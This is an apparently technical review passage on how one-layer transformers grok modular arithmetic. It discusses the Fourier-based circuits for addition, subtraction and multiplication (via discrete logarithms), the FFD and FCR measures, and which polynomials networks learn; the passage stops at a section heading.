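# Furuta et al. on the circuits transformers learn when they grok modular polynomials

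## The question, the trained models and the two Fourier measures

Grokking is delayed generalization in a neural network. The network fits its training examples early but is nearly useless on unseen examples until much more training makes it accurate on those too. Alethea Power and colleagues first reported the effect in 2022, in small networks trained on tables of arithmetic. In *Towards Empirical Interpretation of Internal Circuits and Properties in Grokked Transformers*, Furuta, Minegishi and colleagues (2024) looked inside such networks after they had grokked to find out whether an explanation other researchers had worked out for addition also holds for subtraction, multiplication and polynomials.

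The arithmetic is modular, so numbers run from 0 to p − 1 and wrap around at the modulus p, like hours on a clock. With a modulus of 7, for example, 5 + 4 is 9, which wraps around to 2. A full table of such sums has p × p entries. A researcher can train the network on a random share of them (the train fraction, r) and test it on the rest. For p = 97 the table has 9,409 entries, so at r = 0.3 the network trains on about 2,800 and is tested on the other 6,600. Memorizing the training entries doesn't help with the test entries, so a network that gets both right must have learned some rule.

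### How a grokked transformer adds

Nanda, Chan and colleagues (2023), in *Progress Measures for Grokking via Mechanistic Interpretability*, found the rule for addition by taking apart a one-layer transformer trained modulo 113. A transformer, the type of network behind today's language models, turns each input symbol (a token) into a vector, moves information between tokens in a step called attention, passes the result through a layer of hidden neurons and ends with a score, or logit, for every possible answer. In the grokked network these parts carry out the following computation:

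1. The embedding, the matrix that turns each input number into a vector, places the number a on a circle at the angle wa, in the form of the two values cos(wa) and sin(wa). The step is w = 2πk/p, where the whole number k is the frequency. The network does this for a handful of frequencies at once.
2. Attention and the hidden neurons add the two angles through the identities cos(w(a + b)) = cos(wa)cos(wb) − sin(wa)sin(wb) and sin(w(a + b)) = sin(wa)cos(wb) + cos(wa)sin(wb).
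3. The neuron-logit map, the matrix that turns the activations of the hidden neurons into a score for each possible answer, gives every candidate c the value cos(w(a + b − c)) = cos(w(a + b))cos(wc) + sin(w(a + b))sin(wc). This equals 1 if c is the right answer and less than 1 otherwise.
4. The values for the different frequencies add up, and the candidate with the highest total is the network's answer.

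Take 5 + 4 modulo 7 again. At frequency 1 each unit is worth 51.4 degrees, so 5 sits at 257.1 degrees and 4 at 205.7. Together they make 462.9 degrees, which is one full turn plus 102.9, the angle of the number 2. The scores at the three available frequencies are:

| Candidate c | k = 1 | k = 2 | k = 3 | Total |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 2 | 1.00 | 1.00 | 1.00 | 3.00 |
| 1 and 3 | 0.62 | −0.22 | −0.90 | −0.50 |
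| 0 and 4 | −0.22 | −0.90 | 0.62 | −0.50 |
| 5 and 6 | −0.90 | 0.62 | −0.22 | −0.50 |

One frequency is enough to rank the candidates correctly here, though the next-best scores are fairly close to the top one. With a modulus of 97 the gap is much smaller, and at frequency 1 the two neighbours of the right answer score 0.998. Adding other frequencies widens the gap, because a candidate next to the answer on one circle is far from it on another.

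The network that Nanda and colleagues analyzed relied on five of its 56 possible frequencies (14, 35, 41, 42 and 52), which they called key frequencies. A weighted sum of the five cosines accounted for 95% of the variance in the logits. Ablations gave stronger evidence that the network relied on these frequencies. Deleting any one of them from the logits significantly raised the loss (the error that training minimizes), while deleting everything except the five lowered it by 70%.

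Later work has revised step 2 more than the other steps. In *Uncovering a Universal Abstract Algorithm for Modular Addition in Neural Networks*, McCracken, Moisescu-Pareja and colleagues (2025) treat each frequency as a coarse sorting of the possible answers into groups of near neighbours, with the right answer where the groups overlap. They prove that the number of frequencies needed grows only with the logarithm of the modulus. For p = 97, their bound implies that with six randomly chosen frequencies, there is at least a 90% probability that every wrong answer scores below the right one by more than a tenth of the top score. In *On the geometry and topology of representations*, Moisescu-Pareja, McCracken and colleagues (2025) found that the waves of a and b are only added together when they reach the hidden neurons, even in networks whose attention was supposed to multiply them. Furuta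 and colleagues assume the older account because their transformer has attention. Their measurements are still valid under the newer account, because they concern the waves in the embedding and in the neuron-logit map, and both accounts have a few waves in each.

### Three hypotheses

The same algorithm works for subtraction with a change of sign. Multiplication is harder to predict, because no comparable identity turns the waves of a and b into the wave of a × b, and for most polynomials no algorithm is known. Furuta and colleagues therefore hypothesized that each modular operation has its own distinctive Fourier pattern or internal circuit, that networks which have grokked similar operations share features, so parts of one could work in another, and that training on a mixture of similar operations makes grokking easier. Testing the first hypothesis requires comparing weights. To test the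 other two, they moved frozen parts of grokked networks into new ones and trained single networks on several tasks.

The work first appeared in 2024, as a preprint in February and as a contributed talk at an ICLR workshop, under the title *Interpreting Grokked Transformers in Complex Modular Arithmetic*. The talk's abstract describes Fourier patterns and doesn't mention mixtures of tasks. The final version, which *Transactions on Machine Learning Research* published under a new title in November 2024, opens with the three hypotheses.

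### The trained models

Each network has a single layer, with four attention heads, a 128-dimensional embedding and 512 hidden ReLU neurons, which pass on positive inputs and output zero for negative ones. Furuta and colleagues trained the networks with AdamW, a common variant of gradient descent, using the whole training set at every step. They set weight decay, which constantly pulls all weights towards zero, to a high value of 1.0. In experiments by Nanda and colleagues, networks did not grok modular addition without weight decay or some other form of regularization.

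Each result is an average over three random seeds, and p is 97 except in a check with 59 and 113. The researchers trained the models for up to 300,000 steps and then judged whether grokking had occurred. An operation that "does not grok" in their tables had not done so by then, but because grokking is delayed, it might do so with longer training.

Most of these settings match those of Nanda and colleagues, but the input differs. Nanda and colleagues fed their network a, b and an equals sign, added positional embeddings (vectors that mark each token's place in the sequence) and took the answer from the position of the equals sign. Furuta and colleagues feed in a, a symbol for the operation, and b. They leave out positional embeddings and take the answer from the last token, b.

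As a result, a and b reach the hidden neurons differently. Furuta et al. do not draw this conclusion, but it follows from the equations in their appendix. The vector at the last position is the embedding of b plus whatever attention adds, so b has a direct route to the hidden neurons, while a can arrive only through attention. Without positional embeddings, this difference is also the only way the network could distinguish a − b from b − a. In the earlier design, both numbers came in the same way, through attention.

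### Fourier Frequency Density and Fourier Coefficient Ratio

To compare dozens of operations, Furuta and colleagues needed numbers that do not presuppose a known algorithm. They built two from the Fourier transform of a weight matrix, which splits the matrix into waves. For the embedding W, in which column W(t) is the vector for the number t, the cosine and sine components at frequency k are, up to a constant factor,

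μₖ = Σₜ W(t) cos(2πkt/p)  and  νₖ = Σₜ W(t) sin(2πkt/p).

Each is a vector, and its length ‖μₖ‖ or ‖νₖ‖ is the strength of that wave. Frequencies above p/2 duplicate those below, which leaves K = 48 of them for p = 97. (The definition as printed sums over only the first 48 numbers. The example code for the Fourier analysis sums over all 97, as the transform requires.)

Fourier Frequency Density, or FFD, is the share of components that are strong relative to the strongest of their kind:

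FFD = (number of k with ‖μₖ‖ > η · maxᵢ‖μᵢ‖ + number of k with ‖νₖ‖ > η · maxᵢ‖νᵢ‖) / 2K, with η = 0.5.

If 5 of the 48 frequencies are strong in both sine and cosine and the rest are weak, FFD is 10/96, or about 0.10. It cannot fall below 2/96, because the strongest cosine and the strongest sine always count as strong.

Fourier Coefficient Ratio, or FCR, is the average balance between the two kinds of wave:

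FCR = (1/K) Σₖ min(‖μₖ‖/‖νₖ‖, ‖νₖ‖/‖μₖ‖).

If the sine is a third as strong as the cosine at every frequency, FCR is 1/3. If all the cosines are also equally strong, FFD is 1, its maximum, because its formula compares sines only with other sines. The two measures can therefore change independently, as they do in the embedding, where grokking lowers FFD for addition and FCR for multiplication.

The FCR formula gives all 48 frequencies equal weight, including those the network does not use. If five key frequencies each had a lopsided ratio of 1/3 and the 43 idle ones were perfectly balanced, FCR would be (5/3 + 43)/48, or 0.93, so a strong bias in a sparse network would hardly show. Both measures also use the additive Fourier basis, the sines and cosines of the number itself, for every operation, although this basis is the natural one for addition. A high FFD is evidence that a network is not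 sparse in this basis, but the network could still be sparse in another.

### Timing and the threshold

Furuta and colleagues present FFD and FCR as progress measures. Barez, Wu and colleagues (2026), in *Understanding AI from the Inside*, a survey of research on the internal workings of neural networks, define a progress measure as a quantity that varies continuously as a mechanism forms, so it can track the mechanism before the network's behaviour changes. Nanda and colleagues devised the two losses on which such measures are modelled. For restricted loss, they delete everything but the key frequencies from the logits and measure how well the remainder predicts. For excluded loss, they delete the key frequencies and measure how well the network does on its training data, which shows how far it still depends on memorized answers.

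These losses split the training run into three phases. Up to about epoch 1,400 (an epoch here is one training step), the network memorizes the training data. From then until epoch 9,400, as the adding circuit forms, excluded loss climbs and restricted loss begins to fall, but ordinary training and test loss stay flat. Between epochs 9,400 and 14,000, weight decay removes the memorized solution and test loss drops suddenly. The excluded and restricted losses therefore start to show the circuit forming about 8,000 epochs before test loss drops.

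No such lead has been shown for FFD or FCR. In the curves that Furuta and colleagues plot for the embedding, whichever measure responds reaches its inflection point at about the same time as test accuracy saturates, when the accuracy curve already shows that the model has grokked.

Even this coincidence depends on the threshold η. When the researchers lowered it, FFD for a + b, a − b and ab + b began to fall only after test accuracy had reached 100%. When they raised it, FFD settled too fast for their purpose. They chose 0.5 based on these comparisons, so the match in timing is partly a result of that choice and cannot count as a finding about the networks. FFD falls sooner with a higher threshold because, as the key waves grow and the others shrink, each of the others drops below half the strength of the strongest wave before it drops below a fifth.

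FFD would react sooner with a higher threshold, but a rough calculation for an untrained network suggests that the threshold can't usefully be raised much. The strength of each wave in a random 128-dimensional embedding varies by about 6% around the mean, so the weakest of 48 is roughly three quarters as strong as the strongest. At η = 0.5, an untrained network therefore starts with an FFD of 1, as it should. With η much above 0.75, FFD would be below 1 even for a random embedding, wrongly indicating sparsity.

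Nanda and colleagues had already tracked a measure closely related to FFD, and its timing supports the same conclusion. They computed the Gini coefficient, a standard index of inequality, over the strengths of the Fourier components in the embedding and the neuron-logit map. It rose sharply during the final cleanup phase, together with test accuracy. A measure of sparsity in the weights therefore seems to track the removal of the memorized solution more than the formation of the new one. *ILDR* (2026), a paper on detecting grokking early, similarly reports that the norm of the weights typically shifts at or after the transition and that the entropy of their singular values gives limited warning.

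Restricted and excluded loss both require the key frequencies, which Nanda and colleagues read off the finished network, so the 8,000 epochs of warning are available only in hindsight. Barez and colleagues find that nearly all the evidence for internal early-warning signals is also retrospective. FFD needs no knowledge of the final network and could be computed during training. It also did not change in the run on ab + b at r = 0.3, which failed to grok, so it does separate success from failure. For advance notice without a known algorithm, the curvature of the loss around the network's path through training looks more promising. According to *Early-Warning Signals of Grokking via Loss-Landscape Geometry* (2026), it starts to rise 600 to 1,600 steps before generalization.

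FFD and FCR are better suited to describing what a network has learned than to predicting when it will learn it, and even the description depends on which part of the network is measured. In one experiment, Furuta and colleagues froze the embedding at its random starting values, and the networks still grokked addition, subtraction and multiplication. Both measures would have stayed constant throughout training if taken on that embedding. The Fourier pattern appeared at the output end instead.

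## What the networks learn for subtraction and multiplication

Furuta and colleagues found that a network that has grokked subtraction resembles one that has grokked addition only at the input end, even though subtraction needs only a change of sign in the addition algorithm. The embedding relies on a few strong frequencies, as it does for addition, but in the neuron-logit map the cosines are stronger than the sines. FCR is still high, probably because this bias toward cosines is confined to a few key frequencies.

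### Ablating the subtraction network

To see how much each network depends on its key frequencies, Furuta and colleagues split the logits into three parts: the key frequencies, the other frequencies, and the residual left after subtracting all 48 frequencies. They then computed the loss using only some of these parts.

| Parts of the logits kept | Loss, a + b | Loss, a − b |
|---|---|---|
| All three | 1.0 × 10⁻⁷ | 1.3 × 10⁻⁷ |
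| Key frequencies only | 5.0 × 10⁻⁸ | 0.71 |
| Key and other frequencies | 5.0 × 10⁻⁸ | 0.56 |
| Key frequencies and residual | 1.0 × 10⁻⁷ | 5.3 × 10⁻⁶ |
| Other frequencies only | 4.58 | 7.74 |
| Residual only | 5.39 | 21.8 |
| Other frequencies and residual | 5.38 | 21.9 |

For scale, a uniform guess among 97 answers has a loss of ln 97, or 4.57.

The addition network needs only its key frequencies, and its loss halves when everything else is removed. Removing everything else from the subtraction network raises its loss from 1.3 × 10⁻⁷ to 0.71. Most of that increase comes from losing the residual, since removing the residual alone raises the loss to 0.56. Removing only the non-key frequencies leaves the loss at a negligible 5.3 × 10⁻⁶. Furuta and colleagues conclude that the subtraction network holds useful information across all frequencies and even in the residual, but their results support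 the claim about the residual much better than the claim about the frequencies.

It is less clear what the residual contains. In the restricted loss that Nanda and colleagues devised for addition, the frequency parts are waves of the sum a + b. If the subtraction version uses waves of a − b, the residual contains whatever makes the scores for 5 − 3 differ from those for 9 − 7, along with any constant preference for certain answers, neither of which the standard algorithm uses.

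Furuta and colleagues suggest that the cosine bias may represent the fact that a − b differs from b − a, but cosines alone cannot distinguish the two. Swapping a and b only changes the sign of the difference, and cos(w(a − b)) equals cos(w(b − a)). All the information about order is in the sines, which are weaker here, so the bias looks more like a sign that the network has trouble with order.

The network's design may explain this trouble, though Furuta and colleagues do not draw this inference. Only the direct route from b to the hidden neurons distinguishes the two numbers. Attention can tell them apart only by their values, so it tends to treat them alike. The network could still subtract if attention delivered −½ sin(wa) − ½ sin(wb) and the direct route added sin(wb). The sum is −½ sin(wa) + ½ sin(wb), which has the opposite signs that subtraction requires but depends on a cancellation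 that addition does not need.

The ablation is compatible with this account. A network that knew the answer only up to its sign, and gave equal probability to a − b and b − a, would have a loss of ln 2, or about 0.69, close to the measured 0.71. That may be a coincidence, and the 0.56 fits less well. It would help to know whether the truncated network's wrong answers are mostly b − a. Training on subtraction with positional embeddings would test the design explanation more directly.

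### Multiplication as addition of exponents

Furuta and colleagues found that networks trained on multiplication, unlike those trained on addition, use all frequencies about equally in both the embedding and the neuron-logit map, with stronger cosines than sines. FFD in the embedding stays at 1.0 throughout training, while FCR falls as the network groks. Networks trained modulo 59 and 113 show much the same pattern. In the first preprint, *Interpreting Grokked Transformers in Complex Modular Arithmetic*, they suggested that a closed-form description of the algorithm might not be available. In the final version, they wrote only that they had not attempted one.

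A closed form does exist, and it is addition again. Modulo a prime, the powers of a suitable number, called a generator, run through all the nonzero numbers. Modulo 7, the powers of 3 are 1, 3, 2, 6, 4 and 5, after which the cycle starts again. The exponent that produces a number is its discrete logarithm:

| Number | 1 | 2 | 3 | 4 | 5 | 6 |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Discrete logarithm (generator 3) | 0 | 2 | 1 | 4 | 5 | 3 |

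Adding the logarithms of two numbers modulo 6 gives the logarithm of their product modulo 7. For 2 × 6, the logarithms are 2 and 3, which add up to 5, the logarithm of 5. Direct multiplication gives the same result, since 12 wraps around to 5. For 4 × 5, the logarithms add up to 9, which wraps around to 3, the logarithm of 6, and the product 20 also wraps around to 6.

Multiplying nonzero numbers modulo 97 is therefore the same as adding modulo 96 after relabeling the numbers. The relabeling makes no difference to how the network trains, because each number enters as a separate token with a random starting vector, and nothing in the input indicates that 5 comes after 4. It follows that learning to multiply the numbers 1 to 96 is the same problem for the network as learning to add modulo 96. Any real difference between multiplication and addition in these experiments has to come from zero,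 which has no logarithm, or from the fact that 96 is composite and 97 is prime.

Doshi, He and colleagues (2024), in *Grokking Modular Polynomials*, wrote down exact weights for a network that multiplies in this way. It has no attention, and its single layer of hidden neurons squares its inputs instead of applying a ReLU. Each neuron has one frequency k and two random phases, φ and ψ. Up to a common factor, its weights for the inputs a and b and the candidate answer c are

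cos(w·log a + φ), cos(w·log b + ψ) and cos(w·log c + φ + ψ), with w = 2πk/(p − 1).

The neuron adds the first two weights and squares the result, which produces, among other terms, cos(w(log a + log b) + φ + ψ). Multiplying this by the third weight gives half of cos(w(log a + log b − log c)), plus a term that still depends on the phases. Over many neurons with random phases, the unwanted terms average out, and the total is highest for the right answer. This is the score from the addition algorithm with each number replaced by its logarithm, except that a separate neuron handles zero.

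Doshi and colleagues also trained a network of this type on half of the multiplication table modulo 97. They ordered its weights by the logarithm, applied the Fourier transform and measured how concentrated each neuron was on a single frequency. The average concentration rose steadily as the network grokked.

Nguyen (2026), in *The Discrete-Log Clock*, did the corresponding analysis on a transformer. The network had the design that Nanda and colleagues used for addition, and Nguyen trained it on 30% of the products of the numbers 1 to 112 modulo 113. It memorized its examples by about epoch 500 and grokked between epochs 9,000 and 14,000. Nguyen then compared the embedding's spectrum in two bases using the Gini coefficient, which is 0 for a perfectly even spectrum. The coefficient was 0.07 in the additive basis, where no frequency stood out, and 0.58 in the multiplicative basis, where four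 frequencies (2, 8, 47 and 56) were more than five times as strong as the median.

Similarly, 496 of the 512 hidden neurons had more than 85% of their Fourier energy at one frequency of the logarithm, and none did at an additive frequency. This is expected from theory, since *Neural Networks Provably Learn Spectral Representations for Group Composition* (2026) describes the same concentration on one frequency per neuron in two-layer networks trained on generalized modular addition, which includes addition modulo 112.

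Nguyen found sparse spectra with four to seven key frequencies for ten primes between 59 and 113. For the prime 113, the mechanism appeared with about 80% of random seeds, and Nguyen does not say what happened with the others. Nguyen also reports no ablations, so the direct evidence that the network depends on these frequencies is weaker than for addition. The relabelling argument makes up for much of this, because it applies to any network of this kind trained without zero.

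In their equations for multiplication, Doshi and colleagues reorder the weights by logarithm before the Fourier transform, and each neuron then has exactly one frequency. Nguyen is therefore misleading in stating that their solution required dense Fourier components and that they, like Furuta and colleagues, analyzed multiplication in the additive basis. The neurons in Doshi and colleagues' solution do together cover all frequencies of the logarithm, but their solution for addition also spreads its neurons over all frequencies. Nguyen added a demonstration in a trained ReLU transformer and an explanation of why Furuta and colleagues saw a dense spectrum.

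### Why a sparse circuit looks dense

The explanation rests on Gauss sums, a standard tool of number theory. Write a wave in the logarithm as a point on the unit circle,

χ(a) = exp(2πik·log(a)/(p − 1)),

whose real and imaginary parts are the cosine and sine that the embedding stores. Because logarithms add, χ(ab) = χ(a)χ(b). The component of this wave at the additive frequency n is

S(n) = Σₐ χ(a) exp(−2πina/p), with a running from 1 to p − 1.

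As a runs through the nonzero numbers, so does b = na, in a different order. Replacing a by b/n turns χ(a) into χ(b)/χ(n), so S(n) = S(1)/χ(n). Since χ(n) has length 1, S(n) has the same length, √p, at every additive frequency. A single peak in the multiplicative basis is therefore flat in the additive basis, and FFD is 1 however few multiplicative frequencies the network uses.

(Nguyen's additive waves have a period of 112, where the exact result needs 113. This slightly blurs the comparison but doesn't threaten its conclusion.)

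*Cross-Trajectory Chimera Interventions Reveal Dissociable Roles of Weight Magnitude and Direction* (Truong, 2026) shows how much information is lost in the wrong basis. It compares the spectra of two artificial multiplication circuits that use different frequencies, on a scale where 1 means identical. The similarity was 0.9998 with the numbers in their usual order and 0.0000 with the numbers in the order of their logarithms.

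The same algebra may explain the cosine bias. The generator raised to the power (p − 1)/2 is −1, so the logarithm of p − a is the logarithm of a plus (p − 1)/2. Replacing a with p − a therefore shifts a wave of frequency k by k/2 full turns. If k is even, the wave has the same value at a and p − a. Modulo 7, for instance, the wave with k = 2 puts the numbers 1 to 6 at 0, 240, 120, 120, 240 and 0 degrees, which is the same sequence forwards and backwards. A function with this symmetry is a sum of cosines only. If k is odd, the wave changes sign between a and p − a, so it is a sum of sines only.

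Applying this to the bias that Furuta and colleagues measured is an inference that neither they nor Nguyen makes. Three of the four key frequencies in Nguyen's network are even (2, 8 and 56) and one is odd (47). If all four waves were equally strong and in separate directions of the embedding, the cosines would be √3 times as strong as the sines at every additive frequency. FFD would be 1 and FCR 0.58, which matches the pattern for multiplication. The bias could never be total, because even waves have the same value at c and p − c, so a network with only even frequencies could not distinguish these two answers.

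Parity does not explain why the bias should always favour cosines. A network with mostly odd frequencies would have stronger sines, and one with equal shares of odd and even frequencies would grok without any fall in FCR.

Zero could supply a consistent direction. Nguyen and Truong left it out of their training data, Truong partly because it distorts the spectrum. Furuta and colleagues kept it in both the training data and the Fourier transform. At a = 0 every cosine is 1 and every sine is 0, so any difference between zero's vector and the others adds equally to all the cosines and nothing to the sines. The network may represent zero differently because it is the answer to 193 of the 9,409 products, while every other number is the answer to 96.

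The difficulty is that zero's vector would have to be about seven times as long as the others to make the cosines just 1.4 times as strong as the sines. This estimate assumes that the other 96 vectors have length 1 and that their energy is spread evenly over sines and cosines, which gives each wave a strength of about √48, or 7. Leaving zero out of the transform and recomputing FCR would show how much of the bias zero's vector causes.

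### Composite moduli and other algebras

With a composite modulus, zero is no longer the only exception. Modulo 15, for example, 4 × 3 and 14 × 3 are both 12, so multiplying by 3 can't be undone, and no single logarithm works for all the numbers. In *Multiplication Beyond Groups*, Chen, Hasan and colleagues (2026) studied what transformers do in this case, mainly modulo 165 = 3 × 5 × 11. They grouped the numbers into classes by their greatest common divisor with the modulus. When no prime divides the modulus more than once, multiplication within each class is invertible. Modulo 15, the numbers 3, 6, 9 and 12 form such a class, and multiplying any of them by 6 leaves it unchanged (6 × 12 is 72, which is 12 modulo 15).

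The embedding's spectrum was hard to interpret with the numbers in their usual order, but it became sparse within each class when the numbers were ordered to follow that class's multiplication. Among the 80 numbers that share no factor with 165, eight of the 79 frequencies carried 97% of the energy. In four smaller classes, four to seven frequencies carried 94% to 99%. One head's attention scores also formed blocks that matched the classes, which suggests that this head helps select the answer's class.

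Chen and colleagues then predicted the logits from the key frequencies of each class. The predictions explained 99% of the variance in one of the smallest classes but only 71% for products within the largest, so part of the computation there is unexplained. They describe their evidence as only correlational, and it doesn't cover any modulus with a repeated prime factor. For a prime modulus, their scheme has two classes, the nonzero numbers and zero, so the multiplication networks of Furuta and colleagues would be its simplest case.

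*From Groups to Rings*, by Zheng, Li and colleagues, provides causal evidence for a similar division. They studied 11 small commutative algebras, number systems in which the order of multiplication does not matter. Algebraic theory splits each system into components that do not interact. The researchers used interchange interventions, which replace part of a network's internal state with the state from another input, to test whether the output changes as the proposed algorithm predicts. In every grokked model, at least 97% of outputs changed as predicted. Mistakes tended to stay within one component. For groups in which the order of multiplication matters, outputs matched the predictions only selectively, though larger models did better.

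Such structure need not appear in the embedding, where Furuta and colleagues took most of their measurements. *Grokking Finite-Dimensional Algebra* (2026) reports that a measure of algebraic structure in a transformer's embedding hardly changed as test accuracy rose. The paper attributes this to the embedding and the output layer sharing weights.

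## Which polynomials the networks can learn

Like multiplication, most of the polynomials that Furuta and colleagues tested are a simpler operation under new labels, and those are the ones their networks learned most readily. They trained on 30% of the table, then on 40%, and so on up to 90%. The smallest fraction that led to grokking was as follows:

| Family | Operation | Smallest r |
|---|---|---|
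| Elementary | a + b, a − b, ab | 0.3 |
| Equal powers | aⁿ + bⁿ for n = 2 to 7, a² − b² | 0.3 |
| Powers of a + b | (a + b)ⁿ for n = 2 to 7, (a + b)² + a + b | 0.3 |
| Powers of a − b | (a − b)² | 0.3 |
| | (a − b)³ | 0.5 |
| | (a − b)⁴ | 0.7 |
| Unequal powers | a² + b, a³ + 2b, a³ − 2b | 0.3 |
| | a² − b | 0.4 |
| Linear | 2a − b, 2a + 3b, 2a − 3b | 0.4 |
| | 2a + b | 0.5 |
| Product plus linear terms | ab + a + b | 0.3 |
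| | ab + b, ab − b | 0.5 |
| Higher degree with cross terms | a² + ab + b² | 0.8 |
| | a³ + ab | 0.9 |
| | a² + ab + b² + a, a³ + ab² + b | none up to 0.9 |

Most of the networks that fail fall far short of full test accuracy. At r = 0.3, the network for 2a + b gets 3.1% of test pairs right, where guessing gives about 1%. The network for a³ + ab² + b gets only 18% right even at r = 0.9. The exceptions are the networks for (a − b)⁴, which score 85% to 92% before they grok, and those for a² + ab + b², whose scores rise with r.

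Power, Burda and colleagues (2022), in *Grokking*, had already tried the four polynomials at the bottom of the table, and their network failed to generalize on a³ + ab² + b even with 95% of the data. Gromov (2023), in *Grokking modular arithmetic*, used a network without attention and never got above 1% accuracy on the same polynomial. Xu (2026), in *Low-Dimensional and Transversely Curved Optimization Dynamics in Grokking*, again found that a² + ab + b² and a³ + ab fail with half the data.

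Furuta and colleagues checked whether the hard polynomials are hard because their answers are less evenly distributed. Over 100 random splits, they compared the answers in the training and test sets and measured the entropy of each. They found no significant difference between polynomials that generalize and polynomials that don't. Counting the answers for p = 97 leads to the same conclusion. There, a² + b², a² + ab + b² and a³ + ab have exactly the same distribution of answers as ab, but ab and a² + b² grok at r = 0.3, while the other two need r to be at least 0.8.

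### Factorizability

Furuta and colleagues argue that networks grok polynomials with cross terms if the polynomials can be factored. They contrast a² + ab + b², which is hard to learn, with (a + b)², which is easy.

In the usual algebraic sense of the word, this is wrong. One of the hard polynomials, a³ + ab, factors as a(a² + b). Another factors modulo 97:

a² + ab + b² = (a − 35b)(a − 61b).

Modulo 97, a² + ab + b² factors into (a − 35b)(a − 61b). For example, when a = 3 and b = 5, the polynomial is 9 + 15 + 25 = 49. The factors are 3 − 175 = −172, which is 22 modulo 97, and 3 − 305 = −302, which is 86. Their product is 1,892, which is also 49 modulo 97. The polynomial a² + b can't be factored, but networks still grok it at r = 0.3.

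The paper's appendix uses the word more narrowly, for powers of a + b or a − b, with or without lower powers of the same kind added. This definition fits the contrast between (a + b)² and a² + ab + b², but it does more to list polynomials the networks learned than to explain why they learned them. It leaves out a² + b and the sums of powers, and it includes (a − b)⁴, which needs almost as much data as a² + ab + b².

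### The sum form

In *Grokking Modular Polynomials*, Doshi and colleagues propose a broader criterion. They expect a network to learn any polynomial that can be written as

h(g₁(a) + g₂(b)),

which means changing each input separately, adding, and then changing the result. Multiplication qualifies through discrete logarithms, provided the logarithms are added modulo 96 and zero is handled separately. Six of the polynomials illustrate the criterion (log is the discrete logarithm and G its generator):

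| Operation | g₁(a) | g₂(b) | h(s) | Smallest r |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| a² + b² | a² | b² | s | 0.3 |
| ab + a + b = (a + 1)(b + 1) − 1 | log(a + 1) | log(b + 1) | Gˢ − 1 | 0.3 |
| 2a + b | 2a | b | s | 0.5 |
| ab + b = (a + 1)b | log(a + 1) | log b | Gˢ | 0.5 |
| a² + ab + b² | none | none | none | 0.8 |
| a³ + ab | none | none | none | 0.9 |

Every tested operation that has a sum form groks by r = 0.7, while the four that lack one need r to be at least 0.8.

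A short count, which none of these papers makes, confirms that a² + ab + b² has no sum form modulo 97. No two rows of its table are the same, and no two columns, so g₁ and g₂ would have to give each number a different value. Each possible sum would then come from exactly 97 pairs, and the number of pairs behind any answer would be a multiple of 97. But the answer 1 comes from 96 pairs. (Multiplication fails this count too and qualifies only because of the exception for zero. Setting aside one row and one column does not rescue a² + ab + b².)

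Doshi and colleagues tested the idea on two-layer networks without attention, training on half of each table. The network reached 100% test accuracy on (4a + b²)³, but only 2.3% when ab was added to the polynomial. It also reached 100% on (2a + 3b)⁴, but only 3.9% when a² was subtracted. The third pair was less clear-cut, because subtracting b from (5a³ + 2b⁴)² left accuracy at 72% modulo 97, though only 2.6% modulo 23.

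Doshi and colleagues state two hypotheses, a weaker one for two-layer networks and a stronger one that includes transformers. As worded, both make the sum form only a sufficient condition for a network to learn a polynomial. Doshi and colleagues also treat the form as the dividing line between learnable and non-learnable polynomials, which is harder to defend given that a² + ab + b² groks at r = 0.8 and a³ + ab at r = 0.9. They have no proof that the form is either sufficient or necessary.

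The criterion also depends on g₁(a) and g₂(b) being single numbers. Park, Kim and Kim (2024), in *Acceleration of Grokking in Learning Arithmetic Operations via Kolmogorov-Arnold Representation*, show that every commutative operation has a sum form if g₁(a) and g₂(b) can be vectors of three numbers. Vectors of two numbers are enough for a² + ab + b², because it is half the sum of (a + b)² and a² + b². These are also the two operations that help networks learn it when included in a training mixture. But h would then have to combine two numbers, so h could be as hard to learn as the original polynomial.

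Suitable weights can exist even when training fails to find them. Doshi and colleagues built a network by hand that computes polynomials outside the sum form. One small network multiplies the right powers of a and b for each term, a softmax step concentrates the result almost entirely on one number, and a last network adds the terms with their coefficients. For example, it computes 2a⁴b + a²b² + 3ab³ modulo 97 correctly for every pair of inputs. This network is deeper than the one-layer transformers of Furuta and colleagues, so it does not settle whether those transformers' difficulty comes from training or from having too few layers.

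### Fourier patterns in the polynomials

Furuta and colleagues describe the spectra of grokked polynomials as superpositions of the patterns they found for elementary arithmetic:

- For a² + b², the embedding uses all frequencies with stronger cosines, like multiplication, but the neuron-logit map is sparse, like addition.
- For a² − b, the embedding combines the sparse peaks of subtraction with the cosine bias of multiplication, and the neuron-logit map is again sparse.
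- For ab + a + b, the spectrum resembles that of multiplication but makes more use of sines.

The sum form can explain these patterns without a mixture of algorithms. Gromov worked out exact weights for sum forms with an invertible h. In that solution, the input weights are waves in g₁(a) and g₂(b), and the output weights are waves in h⁻¹(c), the number that h turns into the candidate c. Extending this solution to the transformers is an inference, but it fits their spectra closely.

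For a² + b², the embedding needs cos(wa²) and sin(wa²). Both have the same value at a and −a, so they contain only cosines of a, and a calculation like the one for Gauss sums shows that they are spread evenly over all frequencies. The polynomial has no further operation after the addition, so the neuron-logit map stays sparse. For a² − b, a single embedding has to hold waves of a² for one input and waves of b for the other, so it is an actual superposition.

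The third case, ab + a + b, is multiplication with every number shifted by one. The shift changes the phase of a wave at frequency n by 360n/97 degrees, which turns part of each cosine into a sine. If multiplication has a cosine bias, ab + a + b should have stronger cosines at the lowest and highest of the 48 frequencies and stronger sines around frequency 24. Examining Furuta and colleagues' networks could confirm or refute this.

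The FFD and FCR readings mostly fit as well. For aⁿ + bⁿ, the embedding behaves as it does for multiplication, while FFD falls in the neuron-logit map. For (a + b)ⁿ, the embedding is instead sparse and the neuron-logit map dense, as expected if the power affects only the answer. In sums of powers, FCR drops more when n is even and FFD drops more when n is odd, which is expected because only even powers have the symmetry that rules out sines.

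FCR in the embedding also drops for (a + b)ⁿ when n is even. This argument does not explain the drop, because the embedding should hold waves of a itself for these polynomials, and computing cos(w(a + b)) requires both the cosine and the sine of each input.

These readings are weak evidence about the algorithm. Raising numbers to the fifth power modulo 97 only reorders them, so a⁵ + b⁵ is the same problem for the network as a + b, yet the embedding for a⁵ + b⁵ looks more like that of multiplication. The polynomial ab + b equals (a + 1)b, which is multiplication with one input relabelled and needs no separate addition step. Yet both measures fall for ab + b, which Furuta and colleagues interpret as addition and multiplication features coexisting.

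For a² + ab + b², FFD did not change during training, but that run failed to generalize, so the result describes a network that has not solved the problem. The spectrum of a network that generalized at r = 0.8 would be better evidence of how a transformer handles a polynomial without a sum form.

### Why 2a + b needs more data than a + b

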